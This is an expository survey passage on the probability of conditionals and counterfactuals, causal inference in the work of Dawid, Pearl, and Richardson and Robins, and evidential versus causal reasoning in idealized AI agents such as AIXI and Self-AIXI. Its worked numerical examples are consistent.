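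A more promising approach is to deny that "if A, O" always expresses the same proposition. Lewis accepted that his proofs don't apply to this view. *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) develops it by letting the proposition depend on which evidence is salient, and uses two models to show that the resulting version of the equation is consistent. In the die example, "if it's even, it's a six" would express different propositions before and after the report.

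Others give up the usual laws of probability for conditionals. On the trivalent approach, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, a conditional is true if A and O are both true, false if A is true and O is false, and undefined if A is false. Its "probability" is its probability of being true given that it is true or false. The die conditional gets 1/3 before the report and 0 after it, as it should. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) builds a theory of reasoning on this approach.

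Schwarz explains in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* that Lewis's proof doesn't apply to these quantities because they don't obey the rules of probability it uses. They also create a problem for sentences such as "if it's even I win, and if it's odd I lose". One half always has a false "if" part, so on de Finetti's rule for "and" the whole sentence can never be true. Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues (2019) instead treat conditionals as random quantities in *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals*, and avoid triviality by rejecting the principle that "if A, then if B, C" is equivalent to "if A and B, C".

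### Conditional belief without a proposition

Ernest Adams proposed in 1965 that people are willing to assert an indicative conditional "if A, O" to the extent that they find O probable given A. Lewis thought this well established and asked only how to explain it. Adams's theory doesn't treat the conditional as a proposition with a probability of being true, and Dorothy Edgington became the best-known defender of this view. In her presidential address *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) holds that someone who believes "if A, O" believes O under the supposition of A, and doesn't believe that anything in particular is the case.

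Edgington compares conditionals with the word "most". "Most taxis are yellow" is about the proportion of taxis that are yellow, and there is no general way to rephrase it as "most things are X" for some property X. Similarly, the one-in-three figure for the die is the proportion of sixes among even rolls, not the proportion of all rolls in which some further fact holds.

Lewis's proof doesn't force this conclusion, and Lewis himself came to prefer Frank Jackson's account, on which an indicative conditional is a proposition that is false only when A is true and O is false. The die conditional is then true for a six and for every odd roll, so its probability is 2/3. Jackson appeals to the conventions for using "if" to explain why people are only one-third willing to assert it. On this account, the conditional is still a proposition, but the agent's suppositional belief is not its credence in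 that proposition, so a designer can't replace one with the other.

### Does the argument carry over to counterfactuals?

Many philosophers accept Adams's view of indicative conditionals but give counterfactuals ordinary truth conditions. Edgington thinks the two kinds of conditional are too closely related to be treated so differently. In one of her examples, a doctor tells Fred she is about 90% sure that he will be cured if he has an operation. Fred declines, and the doctor, who has learned nothing new, later says that he would very likely have been cured if he had had the operation. If her first judgment was a conditional probability, the second should be one too.

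Lewis's truth conditions for counterfactuals don't fit the doctor's second judgment. On his theory, roughly, A □→ O is true when O holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. The doctor knows that the operation could have gone slightly differently in many ways and that Fred would have died in some of them. She should therefore be certain that "Fred would have been cured" is false, yet she is 90% confident that it is true.

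One could reply that the 90% belongs inside the conditional, so that the claim is "if Fred had had the operation, he would have had a 90% chance of being cured." Edgington answers that the doctor needn't think the chance was 90% in every relevant world, since the doctor may think some ways of performing the operation were nearly hopeless. It also sounds contradictory to say that Fred certainly wouldn't have been cured by the operation but 90% likely would have been.

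Her view has difficulties, which she admits. Logicians usually define a valid argument as one that preserves truth, so if conditionals have no truth values, arguments that contain them need another definition of validity. Her view also needs a new account of longer sentences that contain conditionals.

Lewis's proof doesn't apply directly to counterfactuals, because nobody identifies their probability with the agent's present P(O|A). In the die example, suppose you know that the roll wasn't a six, and consider the probability that it would have been a six if it had been even. If the roll was a two or a four, that probability is zero, and if it was odd, 1/3 is reasonable. The overall probability is then 1/5, the same figure that ruled out this identification for the indicative.

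The proof can be revived with objective chances. Brian Skyrms proposed that an agent's credence in "if A were true, O would be true" should equal the agent's expected chance of O given A. *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2016) illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. The credence that it would land heads if tossed is (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/2.

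Robert Williams argued in 2012 that even a weak principle of this sort makes Lewis's argument apply to counterfactuals. Suppose an agent knows the chances, given by a function ch. Under Skyrms's proposal, its credence in A □→ O is ch(O|A). But an agent that knows the chance of a proposition should normally adopt it as its credence, so its credence in A □→ O should also be ch(A □→ O). Hence ch(A □→ O) = ch(O|A), which is the equation Lewis refuted, with chance in place of credence. If conditioning a possible chance function on O or on not-O always gives another possible chance function, the same five lines show that ch(O|A) = ch(O).

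This argument depends on Skyrms's proposal, which has a well-known counterexample. In a case due to Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on heads, and a fair, indeterministic coin then lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" seems true, because your bet wouldn't have affected the toss. But the chance of winning, given a bet, was one half. So the triviality argument for counterfactuals doesn't rule out counterfactual propositions, only a simple link between them and chance that Morgenbesser's case already casts doubt on.

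### Hájek's criticism of Edgington

Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, asks whether Edgington can call her numbers probabilities. The laws of probability cover compound statements, such as "P or not-P", and the standard definition of "or" uses truth values. If "someone else would have shot Kennedy" has no truth value, it is unclear why the claim that either this or its negation holds should have probability 1. Other sentences without truth values, such as "Shut up!", don't have probabilities.

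He also doubts that the numbers guide action as credences do. Suppose you know that nobody tossed a certain fair die at noon. Edgington would have you give 5/6 to "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed above one". But if a bet on that result is called off when there is no toss, it is worth nothing to you, because you know it is off. Only someone who still thought the toss might happen could use the 5/6 to decide how to act. If your numbers broke the laws of probability, that imaginary person would lose money, not you.

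These are serious objections to a theory of counterfactual statements, but weaker objections to an agent's table of options and outcomes. The entries in the "bus" row are for "on time" and "late", which are ordinary propositions with truth values. Hájek accepts that incompatibility makes sense within a single supposition. The problem he raises comes from combining conditionals with different "if" parts, which the agent never has to do. While the agent is deliberating, it also doesn't know yet which bets will be called off.

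### Imaging and Stalnaker's conditional

The best case for counterfactual propositions comes from imaging, the rule for subjunctive supposition in the Kennedy table. Imaging on A moves the probability of each world w to f(A, w), the closest world to w where A is true. If A is true at w, f(A, w) is w itself. On Stalnaker's theory, A □→ O is true at w exactly when O is true at f(A, w).

In a simplified version of the bus example, the bus is on time if the roads are clear and late if they are busy. The invented credences below describe an agent that tends to take the bus on clear days.

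| World | Credence | Closest world where it takes the bus | Credence after imaging | "If it took the bus, it would be on time" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Bus, clear roads | 0.4 | World 1 | 0.6 | True |
| 2. Bus, busy roads | 0.1 | World 2 | 0.4 | False |
| 3. Walks, clear roads | 0.2 | World 1 | 0 | True |
| 4. Walks, busy roads | 0.3 | World 2 | 0 | False |

After imaging, the agent is on time only in world 1, which has a probability of 0.6. The conditional is true in worlds 1 and 3, whose original credences also add up to 0.6. This is no coincidence. Imaging gives O the total credence of all the worlds w for which O is true at f(A, w), and those are precisely the worlds where Stalnaker's conditional is true. So

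P(O‖A) = P(A □→ O)

for every credence function, including the ones that result from learning. This doesn't conflict with Lewis's proof, because P(O‖A) here isn't P(O|A). The conditional probability of being on time given that the agent takes the bus is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper built a causal decision theory on this idea in 1978. They rank options by

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O, A)

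With the earlier utilities of 8 for a punctual bus ride and −2 for a late one, the bus is worth (0.6 × 8) − (0.4 × 2) = 4. The evidential formula gives (0.8 × 8) − (0.2 × 2) = 6, because it counts choosing the bus as a sign of clear roads.

Gibbard and Harper also showed when the two theories agree. If the agent does take the bus, the conditional is true exactly when the bus is on time, so P(A □→ O|A) = P(O|A). If taking the bus is not evidence about whether the conditional is true, then P(A □→ O|A) = P(A □→ O), and the two formulas give the same value. In the table, taking the bus raises the probability of the conditional from 0.6 to 0.8, so the formulas give different values. The act is also evidence about the conditional in Newcomb's problem.

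This theory does treat belief under a supposition as the probability of an "if" statement, but the statement is a counterfactual instead of an indicative. Its weak point is the assumption that there is always a single closest world. If nobody tosses a fair coin, a world where someone tosses it and it lands heads seems just as close as one where it lands tails. "It would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are then both false under Lewis's truth conditions. An agent that used those truth conditions in Gibbard and Harper's formula would give both outcomes a weight of zero, and so would value a bet on the coin at zero, whatever the prize.

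Imaging can handle ties by splitting the probability between the tied worlds, which gives heads and tails one half each, but these are no longer the probabilities of Lewis's counterfactuals. Schwarz notes Lewis's own result that imaging matches the probabilities of counterfactuals only on a theory like Stalnaker's. Stalnaker called conditionals with such ties indeterminate. Edgington complains that this makes a vast number of ordinary counterfactuals indeterminate and leaves open how confident anyone should be in them.

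Schwarz sees no need for a match. In his view, the "if" in "if A, it would probably be that O" specifies which supposition "probably" is about, so the sentence means that P(O‖A) is high, and there is no further proposition whose probability has to be explained. In an earlier post, *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, he calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". That seems right, because someone who dislikes the result of imaging can usually change which worlds count as close.

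### Bradley and Leitgeb

Richard Bradley treats counterfactuals as propositions by adding to the space of possibilities. In his models, a possibility specifies both what is actually the case and what is the case under each supposition. For the untossed coin, there are two possibilities that agree on every actual fact but differ on whether the coin would have landed heads or tails. If an agent gives each a credence of one half, the proposition "it would have landed heads" has a probability of one half. In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, Bradley (2021) considers it settled that truth conditions are compatible with the suppositional view: "there is no inconsistency."

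The enriched space requires a kind of fact that the rest of the world doesn't settle. Edgington asks whether even God could know which ball you would have picked out of a bag if you had picked a red one. If not, there seems to be nothing for a credence about which ball it would have been to be right or wrong about. The enriched space also doesn't avoid Lewis's result for indicatives. After the report that the die isn't a six, the agent would have to revise what is the case under the supposition of an even roll. If it only discards the possibilities in which the roll is actually a six, it ends up with 1/5 again.

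The 2021 paper also proposes a rule for how confident to be in a counterfactual. Bradley imagines an expert who reasons perfectly and knows everything anyone could know at the time. Your credence in A □→ O should be the credence in O given A that you expect her to have. This gives the right answer for Morgenbesser's coin, because once the coin has landed heads, the expert knows it did and is certain that a bet on heads would have won.

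Bradley himself raises a difficulty for this. Jim, an investor, puts his money into housing rather than ostrich futures and gets rich, while ostrich futures do badly. The expert knows that Jim got rich. If she keeps that belief while supposing that he bought ostrich futures, she will conclude that they would have made him rich too. She also knows that he didn't buy them, so Bradley uses conditional probabilities like Rényi's instead of the ratio formula. He says that she can work out from the state of the market how ostrich futures would have performed. That is sensible, but it means that the expert already has a belief under a supposition. The account therefore uses suppositional belief to explain credence in a counterfactual, rather than the reverse.

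In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, Leitgeb (2012) proposes that A □→ O is true when the conditional chance of O given A is very high. So "if you struck the match, it would light" can be true even if there is a tiny chance that the match would fail.

Leitgeb then distinguishes two degrees of belief, which he thinks serve different purposes. One is the agent's credence that the counterfactual is true, and the other is its degree of belief in O under the supposition of A. If Fred's doctor is certain that the chance of a cure was exactly 90%, and "very high" means above 99%, her credence that "he would have been cured" is true is 0, while her suppositional belief is 0.9. If she is instead 90% sure that the chance was 1 and 10% sure that it was 0, both degrees of belief are 0.9. Leitgeb proves a triviality result of his own, that the two are always equal if the world is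 deterministic but can't always be equal if it isn't.

Hájek objects that "would" and "would very probably" don't mean the same thing. If a doctor tells your father that he would survive if he took a pill, and he takes it and dies, you have a better case in court than if she had said that he would very probably survive. Hájek also describes a lottery that has 1,000,001 tickets and is never drawn. If a chance above 0.999999 is enough for truth, then for each ticket it is true that it would have lost if the lottery had been drawn. Together these counterfactuals seem to imply that every ticket would have lost, although one would have won. Leitgeb can avoid the contradiction by denying that true counterfactuals with the same "if" part can always be combined. In later work he lets them be combined and avoids the contradiction by making the truth of counterfactuals depend on context.

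Hájek himself concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are false, including "if I had dropped the plate, it would have fallen". Whatever the merits of this as a theory of English, an agent shouldn't use such truth conditions in Gibbard and Harper's formula, because it would then give almost no weight to the plate's falling. Leitgeb's conditionals have the same problem when the chance is merely good. To decide, the agent needs the 0.9, which in both cases comes from suppositional belief.

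### Credences in conditionals without credences in options

For the design that gives no credence to options, Lewis's proof means that a designer can't replace every P(O|A) with a credence in one fixed proposition, "if A, O", that obeys the usual laws. The proof doesn't show that counterfactual conditionals lack probabilities. Under Stalnaker's theory, they have exactly the probabilities that imaging produces.

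An agent could even have credences in counterfactual conditionals and none in its options. The four states used earlier to put the walk-or-bus problem into Savage's form are combinations of such conditionals. "Only the bus would be on time" means that the agent would be on time if it took the bus and wouldn't be if it walked. The agent's 0.9 for the bus is therefore its credence in a conditional, P(bus □→ on time). None of the four states specifies whether the agent takes the bus, so the agent can have all these credences without having any about what it will do.

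Lewis's proof also gives the agent no reason to avoid such a view. The equation he refuted applies only when P(A) is above zero, so his argument assumes a credence in A. In the die example, the probability of an even roll is 1/2 before the report and 2/5 after it, and neither number causes a problem.

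## Which formal models leave the action without a distribution?

Several models in statistics and computer science give an agent credences about what would follow from each option but none about which option it will take. They all use a *family* of probability distributions {P_A}, with one distribution for each option A. The option is an index that picks out a distribution, and P_A(O) is another way of writing P(O‖A).

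Statisticians routinely use such families. For example, if a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, the probability of two heads in a row is θ², which can be calculated for every θ without deciding how likely each value of θ is. Positive weights on the index would turn the family into a single joint distribution but, like the act credences in Jeffrey's theory, would leave its members unchanged.

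### Decision nodes

An *influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Round nodes stand for chance variables, such as whether the agent arrives on time, and square nodes stand for decisions, such as how it travels. An arrow from the square node to the round node means the chance of being on time depends on the decision. The round node has a table that gives the probability of arriving on time as 0.6 for walking and 0.9 for the bus. The square node lists the options without assigning them probabilities.

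Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, builds a theory of causality on the difference between the two kinds of node. He considers someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirins. The choice is "a decision variable and does not have a probability distribution". To choose, the person needs only P₁ and P₀, the distributions for how long the headache would last with and without aspirin. If the person doesn't know the average duration in either case, separate beliefs about the two averages are enough, and it doesn't matter whether a high value of one makes a high value of the other more likely.

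Dawid calls P₁ and P₀ *hypothetical* distributions because each rests on the hypothesis that the person takes the corresponding action. He uses "counterfactual" for the response a treated patient would have had without the treatment.

### Treat, do not treat or leave to nature

A person who doesn't know P₁ and P₀ might try to learn them from records of other people's headaches. But those people had their own reasons for taking aspirin or not, and the reasons may be related to how bad their headaches were. To account for this, Dawid adds a *regime indicator*, F, with three values: "treat", "do not treat" and "leave to nature", which means that whoever normally decides still does. A second variable, T, records the treatment the patient receives. F never has a distribution, but T has one under "leave to nature", since some patients get the treatment and others don't. T is fixed under the other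 two regimes.

Ordinarily, two variables are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, which seems to require a distribution for both. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) extends the idea to variables without distributions. Suppose a sample comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ. The range of the sample, its largest value minus its smallest, has the same distribution whatever θ is. One can therefore write "range ⊥⊥ θ", where ⊥⊥ stands for "is independent of", without giving θ a distribution.

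With R for the patient's recovery and a bar for "given", the simplest statement of this kind about treatment is

R ⊥⊥ F | T

If the probability of recovery given the treatment received is the same whether someone imposed the treatment or it came about naturally, the distributions for the different regimes share a component. Records of patients whose treatment came about naturally then give P₁ and P₀ directly. This condition implies nothing about how likely each regime is.

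Constantinou and Dawid's general definition covers statements of the form X ⊥⊥ (Y, Θ) | (Z, Φ). Here X, Y and Z are random variables, while Θ and Φ each give information about the regime and together identify it. The statement is true if, for each value φ of Φ and each bounded function h, a single function of Z gives the expected value of h(X) given Y and Z in every regime where Φ = φ. Someone who knows Z and Φ would therefore not change their predictions about X after learning Y and Θ.

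The definition has to allow for conditional probabilities that don't exist in some regimes. Under "treat", nobody goes untreated, so that regime has no probability of recovery given no treatment. The other two regimes can supply the value. Under certain technical conditions, these mixed statements obey the same rules as ordinary statements of conditional independence, so statisticians can use them the same way in proofs.

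### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose that half of the patients with a disease have a severe form and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, the recovery rate is 0.6 with treatment and 0.4 without it. Among mild cases, it is 0.9 with treatment and 0.8 without. If 1,000 patients are left to nature, the records look like this:

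| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 severe | 400 | 240 | 100 | 40 |
| 500 mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 330 | 500 | 360 |

The treatment helps in both groups, yet only 66% of treated patients recovered, compared with 72% of untreated patients. The treated patients did worse overall because most of them were severe cases, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

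If the doctors treated everyone, half of the treated patients would be severe cases, and the recovery rate would be (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.75. If they treated nobody, it would be (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60. R ⊥⊥ F | T is false here because the probability of recovery given treatment is 0.66 under "leave to nature" and 0.75 under "treat".

Two other statements are true. With S for severity, they are

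S ⊥⊥ F and R ⊥⊥ F | (T, S)

The first statement means that imposing a treatment doesn't change how many patients are severe cases. The second means that patients with the same severity and the same treatment recover at the same rate whether or not someone imposed the treatment. Dawid calls a variable like S a *sufficient covariate*. Together, the two statements justify taking the recovery rates within each severity group from the records and weighting them by the group sizes in the whole population.

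The records alone can't establish these statements. If the doctors also preferred to treat younger patients, and younger patients recovered more often, the rates for treated patients would partly reflect their age and 0.75 would be too high.

Dawid separates the treatment a patient receives from the one the patient was due to receive, which he writes T*, so he can ask what would happen if someone prevented a planned treatment. Of the patients due for treatment, 80% are severe cases, so their recovery rate would be (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.48 without it, compared with 0.66 with it. For patients not due for treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.84 with it, compared with 0.72 without it. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 0.18 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, and the average gain is 0.15, the difference between 0.75 and 0.60.

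T* has a distribution because it is a fact about other people's decisions. Dawid says T* need not even be defined for the person who is now deciding.

A doctor who knows nothing about a new patient's severity should compare 0.75 with 0.60 and give the treatment. Evidential decision theory also recommends treatment if she knows that her choice is unrelated to severity, because her credence that the patient is severe is then 0.5 conditional on either option. The figures 0.66 and 0.72 would be right only for someone whose choices followed severity as closely as the other doctors' did.

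### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, represents each variable as the output of an equation. In the treatment example, severity has its own equation, treatment depends on severity and a random disturbance, and recovery depends on severity, treatment and another disturbance. To represent an intervention, Pearl deletes the equation for treatment and replaces treatment with a fixed value in the other equations. He wrote this as set(T = 1), and the usual notation today is do(T = 1).

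In terms of probabilities, the three equations give

P(S, T, R) = P(S) × P(T|S) × P(R|S, T)

and the intervention removes the middle factor. Of the patients left to nature, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 are severe cases who get the treatment and recover. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.30. The corresponding figure for mild cases is 0.09 / 0.2 = 0.45, and the total is again 0.75.

Pearl defines the causal effect of X on Y as "a function from X to the space of probability distributions on Y". This is a family of distributions indexed by the value of X, so it has the same form as Dawid's P₁ and P₀. It assigns no probability to do(T = 1).

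In 1993, Pearl represented interventions differently, as variables in "an augmented probability space", and calculated their effects by ordinary conditioning. *Pearls of Causality #10* (2021) gives the table for such a variable, F, which has an arrow to T. When F is idle, T depends on its usual causes, and when F is do(T = 1), T is certain to be 1.

A variable in a probability space must have some prior distribution. The effect of treatment is P(R|F = do(T = 1)), and any nonzero prior on F = do(T = 1) cancels out of it, as P(walk) does in Jeffrey's formula. The prior matters when conditioning only on T. If F is idle with probability 0.5 and each intervention has probability 0.25, then P(R|T = 1) is 0.705, a mixture of 0.66 and 0.75 that is wrong both when F is idle and when F sets T to 1.

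Pearl regarded his two methods as equivalent. Dawid agrees that one of Pearl's causal diagrams means the same as a diagram with a regime indicator for every variable. He objects that Pearl usually leaves the indicators out, so a causal diagram looks exactly like one that shows only statistical associations. He also prefers to attach indicators only to variables on which an intervention makes sense. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), Dawid surveys the alternatives and suggests that the cleanest diagram includes the indicators and gives them no distribution.

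### Do both outcomes exist at once?

Dawid disagrees more deeply with the *potential outcomes* approach. That approach assumes that each patient has two responses before anyone decides on a treatment, R(1) with the treatment and R(0) without it. Giving the treatment reveals R(1), and R(0) can then never be observed. Since both are random variables in the same probability space, they have a joint distribution.

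In the treatment example, this would specify how many patients would recover only if treated. The recovery rates of 0.75 and 0.60 do not determine that number, because two joint distributions can both match these rates and still give different numbers.

| What would happen to the patient | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovers either way | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Recovers only if treated | 0.15 | 0.40 |
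| Recovers only if untreated | 0 | 0.25 |
| Doesn't recover either way | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first version the treatment harms nobody, and in the second it harms a quarter of the patients. Both versions give recovery rates of 0.75 and 0.60, and both can fit the separate rates for severe and mild cases. No experiment could distinguish them, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

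Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Dawid thinks the problem isn't fundamental and that the potential outcomes approach creates it by being more complicated than necessary. His own theory has a single response variable whose distribution may differ between regimes, and nothing in it corresponds to the joint distribution of R(1) and R(0).

He seems to be right if the aim is to make a choice. The expected utility of treating depends only on the 0.75, and the expected utility of not treating depends only on the 0.60. The walk-or-bus problem in Savage's form also had more detail than the choice required. Its four states were combinations of potential outcomes, and the agent gave a credence of 0.55 to being on time either way. Any figure from 0.5 to 0.6, with the other three credences adjusted to match, would have given the same values for walking and the bus.

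The joint distribution does matter for some questions about the past. Suppose a patient took the treatment and recovered, and a court wants to know how likely he would have been to stay ill without it. The probability is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2 in the first version and 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53, in the second.

Richardson and Robins (2023) use potential outcomes in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, but they share Dawid's dislike of untestable assumptions. They object to the usual assumption that the disturbances in Pearl's equations are independent, which they say no experiment can test. They reply to Dawid that potential outcomes don't require such assumptions. In their *single-world intervention graphs*, each assumption concerns the potential outcomes of a single intervention, so the graph doesn't restrict how R(1) and R(0) are related.

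To draw such a graph, one splits the treatment node into a random half, which represents the treatment the patient would naturally have had, and a fixed half, which has the value that someone imposes. The arrows that led into the treatment now lead into the random half, and the arrows that led out of it start from the fixed half. The fixed half has no distribution, so the imposed action is an index here too.

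Richardson and Robins welcome Dawid's addition of T* to his theory and explain why he needs it. Suppose that people who take a dietary supplement have lower cholesterol, and the manufacturer hires a company to confirm this with a randomized trial. The company wants more business, so it alters the measuring software until the results match. Given the treatment, measured cholesterol has the same distribution in both regimes, but only because of the fraud. Without T*, Dawid's theory couldn't distinguish this case from one without confounding.

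Richardson and Robins also criticize a step in Dawid's proofs. He sometimes treats the regime indicators as if they were random and independent of one another, then conditions on them at the end to remove this assumption. Richardson and Robins point out that this isn't valid in general, though they show how to fill the gap in his arguments.

Finally, they rewrite his theory by keeping T* and dropping T, and show that the result has the same structure as their own. The distribution of R(1) in their theory corresponds to the distribution of R under F = "treat" in his. This leaves open whether R(1) and R(0) exist together, but neither side needs to answer that question to calculate which treatment is better.

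### AIXI and its model of the environment

A learning agent makes a long series of decisions, using the results of earlier actions to choose later ones. In the standard set-up, it alternates between taking an action and receiving a *percept*, consisting of an observation and a reward. Two separate functions generate the resulting history. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action after any history, and the *environment* gives the probability of each percept after any history and action.

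AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent of this kind that no real computer could run. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out how it works. AIXI considers a vast class of environments that programs can generate, and it gives more weight to simple ones. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, the environment starts with a weight of 2^(−K). After a history h and an action a, AIXI's credence in a percept e is

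ξ(e|h, a) = Σ w(ν|h) × ν(e|h, a)

where the sum is over environments ν, and w(ν|h) is the present weight of each. When the percept arrives, AIXI multiplies each weight by ν(e|h, a) / ξ(e|h, a), so environments that made the percept likely gain weight. It always takes the action that begins the plan with the greatest expected reward.

AIXI's model of the environment contains no probability for the action, which appears only to the right of the conditioning bar. Taking an action doesn't change the model's weights on possible environments, because only percepts do.

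### A model that learns from its own guesses

Other programs learn to predict both actions and percepts, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ortega and colleagues (2021) described how such a *sequence model* can go wrong when it starts to act. In their example, a prize is in one of two boxes, and the model learns by watching an expert who knows which box holds it.

Suppose that the prize is equally often on the left and on the right, and that the expert opens the correct box 95% of the time. In the records, opening the left box is then strong evidence that the prize is on the left. The model, which doesn't know where the prize is, copies the expert by opening each box half of the time. If it opens the left box and treats this as the expert's action, its credence that the prize is there becomes

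(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

But the model was guessing, so the chance is only 0.5.

A mistake like this can be costly. Suppose the prize is $100 and the host offers to reveal the correct box for $10. The offer is worth $50 to someone who would otherwise guess. A model that assigns a 95% probability to finding the prize without help values the offer at only $5 and declines it.

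The error has the same structure as confounding in the treatment example, with the expert's knowledge in place of severity. The expert chose the actions in the records, but the model applies the records' conditional probabilities when it chooses the actions itself. To correct this, Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions. The expert's actions still count as evidence of where the prize is, because the expert knows.

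Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) had already compared evidential and causal versions of an agent that makes a series of choices. Let ρ be the agent's joint model of actions and percepts. The evidential version predicts the next percept with ρ(e|h, a), so it treats its own action as evidence about the world. The causal version uses ρ(e|h, do(a)) and updates only on percepts. If ρ is the expert's records, the probability of the prize is 0.95 under the evidential version and 0.5 under the causal version.

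An evidential agent that knew it was guessing would see no connection between its choice and the prize, and would also arrive at 0.5. The mistake is to use a model of the expert as a model of oneself, so this doesn't refute evidential decision theory.

An agent that allows for this possibility can correct itself. Suppose it gives credence 0.9 to being an informed player, who finds the prize 95% of the time, and 0.1 to being a guesser. The host hides the prize afresh each round. If the first two boxes the agent opens are empty, the odds that it is informed fall from 9:1 to about 1:11, and its credence that it will find the prize next time falls from 0.905 to about 0.54.

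### Agents that predict their own actions

Some designers deliberately give an agent predictions about itself. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has credences about which policy it is following as well as about its environment. AIXI chooses its next action by planning all of its future ones, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its future actions and compares its present options on the assumption that it will then behave as predicted.

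For example, suppose the bus passes a café. The journey is worth 7 if the agent stays on the bus and 2 if it gets off for coffee, while walking is worth 6. AIXI values the bus at 7 because it plans to stay on. If Self-AIXI's credence that it will stay on is 0.5, it values the bus at 4.5 and walks. If that credence is 0.9, it values the bus at 6.5 and takes it.

Self-AIXI's credences about its later actions affect its choice. It also has a credence that it will take the bus now, but it doesn't use that credence to calculate the value of taking the bus.

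Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI behaves like AIXI in the long run. One assumption, which Catt and colleagues didn't prove, is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. According to Meulemans and colleagues, their work and concurrent work by Wyeth and colleagues in 2025 both fill this gap.

Self-AIXI still models itself and its environment separately. The *embedded* agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have credences about whole *universes*, each of which includes the agent. After a history h, a universe λ gives a probability λ(a|h) to the agent's next action and then λ(e|h, a) to the percept that follows. When the agent acts, it updates the weight of each universe:

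w(λ|h, a) = w(λ|h) × λ(a|h) / ρ(a|h)

Here ρ(a|h) is the agent's overall credence that it will take the action a. AIXI has no such step.

Meulemans and colleagues want this step because an agent that deals with other learning agents has to predict them while they are predicting it. It can't represent their beliefs about it without a model of itself. Its own choice may also be evidence about agents that resemble it. They argue that a preference for short programs supports this kind of reasoning, because one description can serve for two similar agents, which makes universes with similar agents simpler.

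Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI agent. With typical payoffs, each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the other copy will make the same choice it does. Cooperating is then worth (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 0) = 2.7 and defecting is worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent gives the other copy the same probability p of cooperating under both options. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, so it defects.

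The kind of update that misled the sequence model leads to cooperation here. In the two-box problem, the link between the action and the prize existed only in the expert's records, but two copies of one program do tend to act alike. A causal theorist would accept this and still defect, because neither copy's choice affects the other's.

Meulemans and colleagues also have a practical reason for choosing the evidential version. Current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. That is true but a weak reason to prefer the evidential calculation, since a model that can't represent interventions is also the kind that makes the two-box mistake.

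An embedded agent's predictions can be reliable in the long run only if the universes it considers include the true one, which contains the agent itself. This condition is hard to meet because an agent that plans perfectly is usually more complex than any of its own hypotheses. Joint AIXI, a 2025 design by Wyeth and Hutter that also predicts actions and percepts together, fails for this reason. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by proving that an idealized predictor can consistently predict universes containing agents that use that same predictor.

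Since the update divides by ρ(a|h), their agent has the same trouble as Jeffrey's with options it is certain not to take. They therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero. The agent can meet this requirement by giving some weight to a universe in which everything, including its own behaviour, happens at random.

To choose, the agent then replaces its predictions about its own actions with a candidate policy π. The probability of a history becomes the product, over all its steps, of π(a|h) × ρ(e|h, a), and the agent looks for the policy with the greatest expected reward. The ranking of policies therefore isn't weighted by the agent's overall credence that it will take a, but it does depend on how the universes differ in the probability they give to a. If every universe halved the probability it gives to a, ρ(a|h) would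 halve too, and the updated weights would stay the same.

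## Should a deliberating agent have a probability for what it will do?

The embedded agent that Meulemans and colleagues propose must assign a probability above zero to every action it might take, while AIXI's model assigns no probability to its next action. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own actions while it is still deciding what to do. Isaac Levi thought it should not, and his slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

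The claim that deliberation crowds out self-prediction has a weak and a strong version. The weak thesis is that an agent gives none of the options it is choosing among a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes the two and argues against the strong one. Most defenders of the strong thesis apply it only to the choice the agent is making now. A traveller who is deciding how to cross town today may still have a credence of 0.7 that he will take the bus tomorrow, and a friend may have a credence about what he will do today.

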